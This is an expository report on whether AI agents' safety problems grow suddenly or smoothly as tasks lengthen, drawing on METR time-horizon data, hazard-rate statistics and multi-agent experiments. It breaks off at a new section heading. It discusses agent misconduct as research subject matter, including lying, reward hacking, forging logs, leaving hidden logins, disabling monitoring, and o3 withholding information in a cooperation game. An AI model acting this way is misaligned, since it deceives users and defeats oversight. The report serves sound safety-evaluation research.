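# Experiments on whether longer AI tasks bring sudden or gradual safety problems

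## Task horizons and the two views of what they do to safety

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a computer command or a web search, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes its next action. The tasks that agents can do have quickly grown longer. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could do programming tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take about twelve hours.

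Before releasing agents, developers test them for misconduct such as lying to users, cheating on tasks, or taking access that nobody gave them. A developer can run thousands of short tests, but it is an open question whether the results still hold when the same agent works alone on a month-long task. There are two broad answers.

A task's horizon is its length. The discontinuity view is that safety changes in kind or in rate past some task horizon, so evidence from short tasks no longer applies to longer ones. The smooth view is that safety problems grow gradually with task horizon, and researchers can extrapolate them from shorter tasks.

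An experiment could show either view to be wrong. A developer could record how often an agent misbehaves on tasks of ten minutes, an hour and a day, then use those rates to forecast the rate for month-long tasks. If the month-long tasks bring far more misconduct than forecast, or a kind with no precursor in the shorter tasks, the smooth view is wrong. If the forecast is accurate and no new kind of misconduct appears, the discontinuity view is wrong for tasks of up to a month. It could still be right about year-long tasks, so its proponents have to say roughly where they expect the break before an experiment can count against it.

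### Four kinds of length

An agent might take ten minutes to move a company's billing system to a new database, when a competent engineer would need a week. The length of this task could mean either the agent's time or the engineer's.

In one sense it is a week long. The time horizon of a model is the human working time of tasks that it completes with 50% probability (or 80%, if one wants more reliability). An agent that manages half of all such week-long jobs has a time horizon of about 40 working hours, however quickly it works. Its run length, meaning the number of steps or tokens it goes through in one continuous attempt, is far more modest: ten minutes might hold two hundred steps. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

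The training horizon is the number of steps over which training credits reward to earlier actions. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts and adjust the model towards whatever scored well. If they scored this agent after every fifty steps and restarted the count each time, no early step would earn credit for a result two hundred steps later, even though the agent now takes two hundred steps in a row. Finally, the goal horizon is how far in the future the outcomes are that a model acts to bring about. For a well-behaved agent, it ends when the database works. If an agent also left a hidden login for its own use next spring, its goal horizon would be months, even though the run lasted ten minutes.

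A long run can also require only a short time horizon. An agent that answers unrelated customer emails for a month needs a time horizon of only a few minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likewise treats a thousand one-hour arithmetic problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

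An agent has more chances to make mistakes during a longer run. A separate concern is that it could have a reason to hide something if its goals extend further into the future. An experiment that lengthens the run may reveal nothing about those goals.

### How METR measures the time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and the procedure has changed little since.

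First METR times people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and gives them the same instructions and tools that the AI will get. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where nobody has finished a task, or nobody has tried, a researcher estimates the length. Then the agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look through suspicious passes for reward hacking, which is scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. Last, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

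success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and b are the two fitted parameters. When t equals h, the fraction is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model would pass 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Setting success to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/b).

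When a model has a 50% success rate, its failures are concentrated in certain tasks rather than spread evenly across all of them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR first estimated the task horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at a little over two hours. When METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose to more than three and a half hours. The table gives the January estimates for four models and the figure Lee reports for Claude Opus 4.6.

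| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | about 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

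(In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a fifth or so. The first four rows predate the correction.)

METR found that task horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the January suite, they doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, or grew roughly sevenfold a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, found some abilities still growing exponentially.

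METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 January-suite tasks that take eight hours or more, and in May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. The November suite has much longer tasks. The dispute about safety depends on the horizon lengths, since a claim that something breaks "at about a week" can be no more precise than the measurements of those lengths.

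Time horizon is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and then get harder steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. A plot of misconduct against time horizon might bend at half an hour because of the scale rather than a change in safety.

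The figure also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's tasks are tidy, and a computer can check whether the model succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents were finishing 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. That would put the 50% horizon for real research at OpenAI at around two to four hours or less, eight months after a model reached twelve hours on METR's suite. Work that calls for judgment is harder still. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful.

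### The case for a break

One argument for the discontinuity view is called "alignment depth". Alignment means giving an AI the aims its developers intend, and the depth of an alignment method is the longest task length at which it still works. For example, a method might work on tasks of up to two hours and fail on longer ones.

The argument begins with an AI that can write only a paragraph at a time. Nobody can tell whether it has preferences about how a character should develop over a novel, because it cannot write novels. Its developers may have trained it to behave very well when writing a paragraph, but they won't know whether they have also shaped its preferences about plot until it can write a book.

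The same argument applies to planning. A chatbot that drafts a sensible five-year plan for a business looks helpful, but it will never carry the plan out, so the plan may show little more than a habit of writing sensible-sounding plans. An AI's consistent choices show what it is steering towards only once it can work on its own plans for weeks or months. By then it can also announce one plan and follow another. On this view, success on short tasks is "shallow alignment", which developers could mistake for progress on a different problem. A further claim is that alignment methods have tended to arrive after the abilities they govern. Anthropic's 2021 method of training models to be helpful, harmless and honest suits exchanges of a few minutes, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment of December 2024, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before answering, suits tasks of hours. A method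 for week-long tasks would be close to impossible to test before models could do them.

A reader objected that developers needn't wait until a model can write a novel. They could ask a model that writes only paragraphs what it thinks of existing novels, or read the reasoning it writes before answering. The author replied that a model probably cannot report accurately how it would behave with abilities it lacks, even if it tries to be honest.

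That reply seems right as far as it goes, but it establishes less than the discontinuity view needs. It shows that some preferences are invisible below a certain ability. It does not show that they appear suddenly, or that they are bad when they do. METR's own curve also suggests that long-range ability arrives by degrees. With a slope of 1, a model with a time horizon of one week would already complete a fifth of month-long tasks, so the first month-long plans should be open to inspection well before a month becomes routine. (The lumpiness of GPT-5's results is a reason for caution, since that fifth might all be tasks of one sort.)

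The author proposes using that window to test long tasks in safe fields first. Suppose AI could handle months of medical research before it could handle months of politics or AI research. Developers could put it in charge of experiments, budgets and trade-offs, and watch whether it favours revenue, saving lives, or its own control over the organisation that hosts it. The author considers this meaningful but not conclusive evidence, since a model could behave well because it suspects a test. The author also doubts that developers will wait for the results, because AI research is too valuable to them. The trend partly supports this doubt. METR based its time horizon on software and machine learning, the same skills that AI research uses, and a horizon of twelve hours in February 2026 would reach a working month around spring 2027 if it doubled every four months.

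### The case for continuity

People who expect safety problems to grow gradually can argue from how an agent works. At each step, the model reads its current input and picks one action. The trained network is the same at step 5,000 as at step 5, and nothing in it changes when a task passes one week. A month of work therefore consists of many short decisions, such as whether to run a command or admit that a test failed, and developers have already tested thousands of decisions like these. If the model handles them well in short tests, it should handle them about as well in long tasks.

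On the smooth view, longer runs would still bring more problems, but a developer could predict the increase from short runs alone. For example, a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step will do so at least once in about 1% of its 100-step runs and about 63% of its 10,000-step runs.

The weak point is the phrase "decisions like these". METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so later decisions in a long task depend on what came before. An agent two weeks into a failing project, with a deadline and a history of fixes that only partly worked, may face choices that no ten-minute test contains. Harm can also come from a combination of ordinary actions, such as copying a password, renting a server and scheduling a job for next month. A test that scores each action separately would pass all three.

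The two arguments are about different lengths. The case for a break concerns time horizon and goal horizon, meaning what a model can plan and what goals it pursues, while the case for continuity concerns run length. Both could be correct, because mistakes might accumulate at a predictable rate even if the first model able to carry out year-long plans behaved in a way nobody had forecast.

### Ngo and Christiano on short measurements and long tasks

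Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, debated many of these issues in the GPT-3 era. Developers can give a model feedback on short tasks, but they want it to do long ones. The question is what the model will carry over from the short tasks to the long ones.

Christiano asked why a system that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes should not predict well over 1,000. Ngo allowed that prediction might be a special case, but said that for most goals, a longer version is a different task. Cutting reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing in common with cutting it over a year, so Ngo argued that a model could not learn a goal of reducing crime that would carry over from one to the other. Ngo thought a general habit of following instructions could generalize to longer tasks, because developers can supply endlessly varied examples of it.

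Christiano replied that the same training fits another habit equally well: doing whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The two habits look the same on short tasks but may lead to different behavior on long ones. Knowing that long tasks are different tasks doesn't help predict which habit the model has learned.

Ngo's best reply distinguished the feedback used to train a model from the evaluations used to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Training feedback must be cheap enough to collect in bulk, while those evaluations can cost thousands of times as much and run for far longer. If a model does well on the long evaluations without having trained on them, instruction-following explains its performance better than the pursuit of high training scores alone. Christiano expected the gap between training and evaluation to be smaller, because developers would design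 their training so that models did well on the expensive evaluations. They might, for instance, collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. He also argued that if training could cover tasks lasting from one second to one month, a range of about six powers of ten, going from a month to two years would add only about one more.

Christiano was the more worried of the two, although that last remark sounds like the smooth view. Ngo thought that narrow goals would not carry over to long tasks, and took some comfort from this. Christiano thought that a motive could carry over and still be the wrong one, in which case the model would keep looking good at every length anyone tested. Consistently good results as tasks get longer therefore don't guarantee safety, because Christiano's bad case would produce them too. Christiano put the chance of a benign outcome, if developers really tried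 for one, somewhere between a quarter and three quarters. The two agreed that the outcome depended on how models generalise, which neither could settle by argument.

### What hangs on the answer

The question matters in practice because it determines whether anyone can rely on short tests to judge longer tasks. Serious misconduct is likely to be rare, and a developer needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand. That many runs is routine for ten-minute tasks but far beyond present means for month-long projects. METR's January suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and even on that suite METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a single model.

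If the smooth view is right, developers can count safety problems on short tasks, extrapolate to longer ones, and check the forecast with a handful of long runs. If the discontinuity view is right, they have to count the problems on full-length tasks, or give agents month-long work more slowly than the agents' abilities would allow. Michael Cohen and colleagues go further, arguing that no test of a sufficiently capable long-term planner would be both safe and informative. Time horizons are growing about sevenfold a year, so developers have little time to wait and see which view is right.

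## What a sudden change would look like in the data

Longer runs bring more violations even if the agent never changes, so a steep rise in violations is not yet a discontinuity.

The hazard rate is the probability that a first violation occurs at a given step, if none has occurred before. With a constant hazard rate p, an agent gets through one step cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

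1 − (1 − p)^n

If every step has the same independent probability of failure, p = 0.001, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10 steps, 10% over 100 and 63% over 1,000.

On a graph with a logarithmic axis for run length, where each tick is ten times the last, these figures form an S-shaped curve. The curve is steepest at around 1/p steps, here 1,000, and a reader could easily mistake this steep section for a threshold in the agent's behaviour. Plotting −ln(1 − P) against run length on a linear axis, where P is the share of runs with a violation, avoids this mistake. The result is a straight line as long as the hazard is constant, and it bends only where the hazard changes.

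A version of the formula holds even when the steps are not independent. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove that if the hazard never drops below some value ε while the agent has not yet broken the rule, the chance of a violation is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Here n counts only the steps where the agent could break the rule. If the rule is not to delete the wrong email, an agent that reads files for 900 steps and deletes emails for 100 has an n of 100.

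If the hazard shrinks as the run goes on, the long-run chance of a violation depends on how fast it shrinks. With a hazard of 0.01/k at step k, the chance of a violation reaches about 13% after a million steps and approaches 100% as the run continues. With a hazard of 0.01/k², it stays below 2% however long the agent runs. The two agents would look much alike in ten-step tests, with chances of about 3% and 1.5%.

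### Three patterns that would count

The clearest sign of a sudden change would be a jump in the hazard rate. For example, an agent might break a rule once in 100,000 steps up to step 1,000, and once in 10,000 steps after that.

Shen and colleagues measured a change in hazard while holding the number of chances to fail fixed. A user gave an agent a task with a safety rule, such as asking before deleting any email, and later told it to resume the task without repeating the rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of cases after a short conversation and 12.4% after a long one. The resumed task was the same in both conditions, so extra chances to fail cannot explain the higher rate. But the study tested only two conversation lengths, so it cannot show whether the rate rose suddenly or gradually between them.

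A change in kind would be a behaviour that appears in long runs but not in short ones, such as forging a log to hide an earlier mistake. Short runs may lack the behaviour only because they gave no occasion for it, since an agent that has made no mistakes has none to hide. Whether the behaviour counts as new also depends on how finely researchers sort behaviour. If they record forged logs only as "dishonesty", and short runs already include other dishonesty, the forgery would count as an increase rather than a change in kind.

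Behaviour can also change its mix without changing in kind. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials of a marshmallow test for agents, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one at the end. Impulse made up 43% of the reasons agents gave for giving in during the first six steps, but only 16% during the last six, by which time fatigue had risen to 20%. To count as a change in kind, a late reason would have to be missing from the early steps altogether. (The models were small or old, and the reasons are what they wrote, which may not be what caused the choice.)

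The third possibility is that forecasts from short runs are accurate up to some run length and fail beyond it. Researchers could notice this without having measured the hazard step by step or named the new behaviour in advance. It is weaker evidence of a sudden change, though, because a forecast can also fail by using the wrong formula. If the hazard climbs slowly and steadily, a forecast that assumes a constant hazard will fail where a better formula might have succeeded. Researchers have not agreed on a formula. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict the agents' reliability.

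### What twenty long runs can show

Suppose an agent has a hazard rate of 0.00001, or one violation per 100,000 steps. The table shows its chance of a violation if that rate stays constant and if it rises tenfold after step 1,000.

| Run length | Constant hazard | Tenfold rise after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 steps | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 steps | 2.0% | 10% |
| 5,000 steps | 4.9% | 34% |
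| 10,000 steps | 9.5% | 60% |

Twenty runs of 10,000 steps would give about 2 runs with a violation if the hazard stayed constant and about 12 if it rose tenfold. Chance would rarely make one case look like the other, because a constant hazard produces six or more such runs less than 1% of the time, and a tenfold rise produces five or fewer about 0.2% of the time.

Two hundred runs of 1,000 steps contain the same total number of steps, but they would give about two incidents with either agent. Even 20,000 such runs would not distinguish the two agents, because they behave identically for the first 1,000 steps.

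Short runs are still useful for measuring the starting hazard, which the example takes as known. If a developer has seen two incidents in 200 short runs, the true hazard could be up to 3.6 times the observed rate (at 95% confidence), so six incidents in twenty long runs would not be surprising. With 20 incidents in 2,000 short runs, the true hazard could be only up to about 1.5 times the observed rate, and one would expect no more than three incidents in the twenty long runs.

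Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the hazard only doubled after step 1,000, the chance of a violation in 10,000 steps would be 17%. A developer would need roughly a hundred long runs for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from the 9.5% expected under a constant hazard. A tenfold rise that came only at step 9,000 would also give 17%. To tell these two cases apart, the developer has to record the step at which each violation happened, not just which runs had one.

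Often there are no incidents to count. If each run has probability q of an incident, the probability that N independent runs are all clean is (1 − q)^N. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After N clean runs, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that q is below 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 clean runs of 1,000 steps, this limit is 1% per run. For 20 clean runs of 10,000 steps, it is about 15%, which is still low enough to rule out the tenfold rise in the table.

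The bound applies only to the lengths and kinds of task in the test. It also assumes that runs are independent, and repeats of one task are not. Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same METR task several times, all its attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Three hundred runs spread over ten tasks therefore provide much less evidence than runs on 300 different tasks.

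### Ord's half-life model

One well-known forecast of how agents perform on longer tasks has already failed, though not because of a sudden change. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that for each minute a METR task would take a human, an agent has the same chance of failing if it hasn't already failed. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day would have a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

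Ord's model predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. It also predicts that the 80% time horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord's curve also fitted the data about as well as METR's, though it had one adjustable number and METR's had two. The fit suggested that a long task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

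Human results did not fit the constant-hazard model. People passed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that take twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight times the half-life, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.5^8, or 0.4%. (Ord's article gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it as the model requires.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors.

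In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant hazard for AI agents as well. A reanalysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the human time for the task and λ sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At eight times the 50% horizon, those values imply success rates of 9% for AI agents and 22% for people, so the curve accounts for the human results that the half-life model did not explain.

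A constant-hazard forecast therefore overestimates failure on long tasks and underestimates it on short ones. A falling hazard appears to be the opposite of what the discontinuity view predicts, but these are failures to finish a task, and an agent's hazard of breaking rules may not follow the same curve. The hazard of ordinary mistakes does not always fall either. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which early errors made later ones more likely, at least in models that did not reason before answering.

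A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling hazard when no single task has one, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to the original article. If half of an agent's runs have a hazard of 0.01 per step and the other half 0.0001, the average starts at about 0.005. By step 500 nearly all the risky runs have failed, and the average among the survivors is about 0.00017, a thirtyfold drop, although the hazard never changed within any run.

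Mixing of this kind can hide a jump, because riskier runs tend to fail earlier, which lowers the average hazard and can offset a rise within each remaining run. If every run has a constant hazard, the average among survivors can only stay level or fall, so mixing alone cannot create a jump. A rise in the average is therefore good evidence that the hazard rose within some runs, provided the researchers follow the same set of runs from the first step. If they compare short tasks with different, longer tasks, the longer ones may just be riskier throughout.

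This can't be determined from METR's data, because each attempt is recorded only as a pass or a fail at the end. Bogdanov and colleagues had a record of every step, so they could calculate the hazard at each one directly by dividing the number of agents that took the small reward by the number still waiting. They then fitted a regression with a separate baseline for every step, which avoided assuming how the hazard changed from one step to the next. About 6% of agents took the small reward at the start. At that rate, 72% would have taken it within 20 steps, but only about a sixth did. Part of the gap probably comes from mixing agents with different hazards, since Bogdanov and colleagues pooled eight models and 64 sets of conditions, including some in which the agent played a child who craved marshmallows.

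The same method would work for safety violations. A run that ends early without a violation should count as clean up to the step where it stopped and then drop out of the count. If researchers treated it as clean for the full length, they would underestimate the hazard at late steps.

### How the choice of measure makes or hides a jump

AI researchers had a similar dispute about model size. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones had. As models grew, performance on some tasks stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

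Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time (0.8^10). At 95% per digit, that rises to 60%. Steady progress on digits therefore looks like a jump when only a perfect answer counts. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by how many characters were wrong, the improvement was gradual. In one large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps appeared under just two measures, neither of which gave partial credit. On larger test sets, small models that had seemed to score zero were sometimes right.

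Wei answered that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because someone who asks for a sum has no use for an answer that is nearly right. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some benchmarks models stayed at chance level until their training reached a certain point and then improved, even under graded scores. So the scoring explains many of the jumps but perhaps not all.

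Whether the agent broke any rule during the run is also an all-or-nothing measure, because every step has to be clean. The graded version is the number of violations per thousand steps, which researchers need to find out whether the agent itself changes. Wei's reply applies here as well. Even one deleted database can be unacceptable, so a company deciding whether to allow a month-long run needs the all-or-nothing measure.

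Averages can also obscure a real sudden change. If an agent starts disabling its own monitoring at step 9,000 of 10,000, the violation rate for the whole run would barely rise.

The choice of axis scales can also hide a rise in hazard or make a gradual one look more abrupt. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.0001 is invisible on a linear hazard axis that runs up to 1%, but obvious on a logarithmic one. If hazard climbs gradually from step 1,000 to step 10,000, the climb takes up nine tenths of a linear run-length axis but only the last quarter of a logarithmic axis running from 1 to 10,000, where it looks more abrupt.

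Human working time is also an uneven axis, because it has a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes where tasks barely get harder for AI. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian, working with Drew Nguyen, found the flat stretch by dropping that assumption. They fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The only constraint on its shape was that difficulty could not fall as tasks got longer. Outside the flat stretch, the curve stayed close to METR's straight line.

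To check that the flat stretch was real, the researchers fitted the spline and the straight line to four-fifths of the task families and used each to predict the results on the rest. The spline was better on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from AIs with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the difference was within the noise.

Researchers can plot misconduct against the fitted difficulty instead of human time, so that they don't mistake the end of the flat stretch for a change in safety. They cannot yet do this for the task lengths in dispute, because the fitted curve stops at 30 hours. Fithian warns that longer tasks may bring new flat or steep stretches, which METR's straight-line method would not detect. An apparent safety break at one week could then reflect a sudden rise in task difficulty.

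### Testing for a breakpoint

The simplest breakpoint model gives an agent one hazard rate before step c and another after it. A researcher can fit this model and a smooth alternative, such as a Weibull curve, to the same runs, then compare how well each predicts runs it was not fitted to. Testing on new runs makes the comparison fair, because the breakpoint model has three parameters to the Weibull's two and can fit noise more easily.

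When a test has few tasks, a gradual decline in success can look like a sudden drop by chance. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that METR's original suite had just 14 tasks of between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the time on the one-to-two-hour tasks and never on the two-to-four-hour tasks. METR's smooth curve for the model, by contrast, implies a success rate of about 26% on a three-hour task. If seven of the 14 tasks were in the longer group, a model with that success rate would fail all seven about 12% of the time.

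Smooth curves can also mislead, because when a curve is rigid, results at one end of the data affect the fit at the other. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that, with its two-parameter formula, better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% time horizon, and that a spline would be preferable. In March, METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, which cut its estimated 50% horizon from twelve hours to nine.

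More than one smooth curve can also fit the data. METR tried about ten alternatives on Opus 4.6, and the reasonable ones differed by a factor of 1.5 on the 50% horizon and 2 on the 80% horizon. Several predicted unseen tasks about equally well. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found four models of METR's trend that fit equally well and give similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. The gap between curves is even larger for rare events. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% time horizon at a twentieth of what METR's formula gives, and neither fits the data better. Serious violations are rare, so a safety forecast depends on the least certain part of the curve. A long-run result that contradicts one smooth curve may therefore match the prediction of another.

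Errors in measuring task length have the opposite effect and make a sudden change look gradual. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. If safety changed suddenly at a true length of eight hours, the change could appear spread over tasks with measured lengths from about three to 24 hours. Step counts do not have this problem, which is a good reason to test first for a sudden change at a particular run length.

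The researcher also has to choose the breakpoint c. If they test 20 possible breakpoints, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% if the tests were independent. Neighbouring breakpoints share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%. The usual remedy is to simulate many sets of runs from the smooth curve, find the best breakpoint in each set, and accept the break in the real data only if it is bigger than nearly all of the simulated ones.

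Simulation cannot correct for unrecorded analysis choices. A researcher who has seen the results can switch from the violation rate to the share of runs with any violation, change the axis, or split one category of misconduct into two. Depending on what they expect to find, they can also place a break wherever the data bend or add pieces to a spline until it bends there too. Both sides therefore have to fix the measure, the run lengths, the smooth curve and the size of break that counts before the long runs begin. In the earlier example of twenty runs of 10,000 steps, they could agree that six or more runs with a violation would count against a constant hazard, and that five or fewer would count against a tenfold rise.

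## Varying episode length in simulated settings while measuring deception and resource acquisition

The most direct way to test whether episode length changes an agent's behaviour is to run one model in the same environment at several lengths set by the experimenter. Comparing episodes by how long the model happened to take is a poor substitute, because a struggling model takes longer and struggling may itself lead to misconduct.

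Three studies each cover part of such an experiment. One varied the length of a game but measured cooperation, another measured deception over a fixed number of tasks, and the third measured runaway consumption at a single length.

### A cooperation game at 10, 20 and 30 rounds

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of one model play a game about sharing office information. The game has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each copy, or agent, starts with different ones. An agent always has two tasks open, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and hand in finished tasks any number of times. Sending carries no penalty, and the sender keeps the information.

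An agent earns money only from the tasks it hands in, so it neither gains nor loses directly by helping others. But Yadav and colleagues told every agent to maximise the group's revenue, so the best policy is simply to ask for what it needs, send what others ask for, and hand in tasks immediately. A program that follows this policy completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

Some models did far worse because they withheld information. OpenAI's o3 reached 95% of the program's score when software answered every request automatically, but 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. In its private notes, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the rules did not reward bargaining.

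The researchers then reran the 20-round game with 10 and 30 rounds, changing nothing else. The table shows the average number of completed tasks with 95% intervals, and the last column compares each average with the program's score at that length.

| Player | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds | Share of perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect-play program | 100 | 204 ± 2 | 314 ± 4 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6 ± 2.6 | 161.0 ± 2.9 | 261.6 ± 5.1 | 77%, 79%, 83% |
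| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6 ± 5.2 | 84.4 ± 31.4 | 215.0 ± 21.0 | 76%, 41%, 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.0 ± 6.8 | 132.0 ± 9.6 | 190.2 ± 7.6 | 66%, 65%, 61% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8 ± 4.8 | 75.2 ± 33.7 | 122.6 ± 36.6 | 66%, 37%, 39% |
| o3-mini | 54.8 ± 2.0 | 102.8 ± 17.3 | 154.6 ± 15.5 | 55%, 50%, 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 ± 6.5 | 62.2 ± 7.3 | 77.6 ± 18.3 | 36%, 30%, 25% |
| o3 | 15.2 ± 10.3 | 34.4 ± 2.6 | 80.0 ± 25.1 | 15%, 17%, 25% |
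| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.0 ± 2.6 | 11.8 ± 1.6 | 11.2 ± 5.4 | 10%, 6%, 4% |

Yadav and colleagues write that the top cooperators "scale smoothly", because their output grew with the number of rounds and their share of perfect play stayed stable. This describes Gemini 2.5 Pro well, but not the paper's other example, DeepSeek-R1, whose share of perfect play nearly halved at 20 rounds and then mostly recovered. The interval at 20 rounds is wide, so some of the dip may be chance.

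When games were three times as long, o3 completed more than five times as many tasks, 80.0 instead of 15.2. The researchers suggest that extra rounds let the agents recover from early confusion, and the number of messages per task did fall from 44 to 19. But the intervals for o3's output as a share of perfect play overlap (5% to 26% at 10 rounds and 17% to 33% at 30 rounds), so the improvement could also be chance.

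None of this measures deception. An agent can deceive by sending a false value, for which only the recipient is penalized, but the comparison of game lengths doesn't count false values. The closest figure is the share of requests that agents answered truthfully. It was lower at 30 rounds than at 10 for all eight models, although o3's fell by less than a percentage point. GPT-5-mini answered 100% of requests in 10-round games, 55% in 20-round games and 54% in 30-round games, which might look like a threshold between 10 and 20 rounds.

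At least part of the fall has a more ordinary explanation. Each time an agent sends a piece, one more agent holds a copy, so later in the game an agent can ask several holders for the same piece and needs only one to answer. Even the perfect-play program, which never withholds anything, answered only 96.5% of requests in 30-round games. The answer rate also depends on how the researchers calculated it. For 20-round games, o3-mini's rate is 71% in the comparison of lengths and 95% in the main results.

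Another difficulty is that every prompt told the agents how many rounds the game would last. If they had ignored this, a 30-round game would have begun just like a 20-round game, and subtracting one average from the other would give the number of tasks completed in the last ten rounds. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference is 131, but the perfect-play program managed only 110. Either the averages are very noisy, or the agents played differently from the start because they knew how long the game would last.

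### Deception over fourteen dependent tasks

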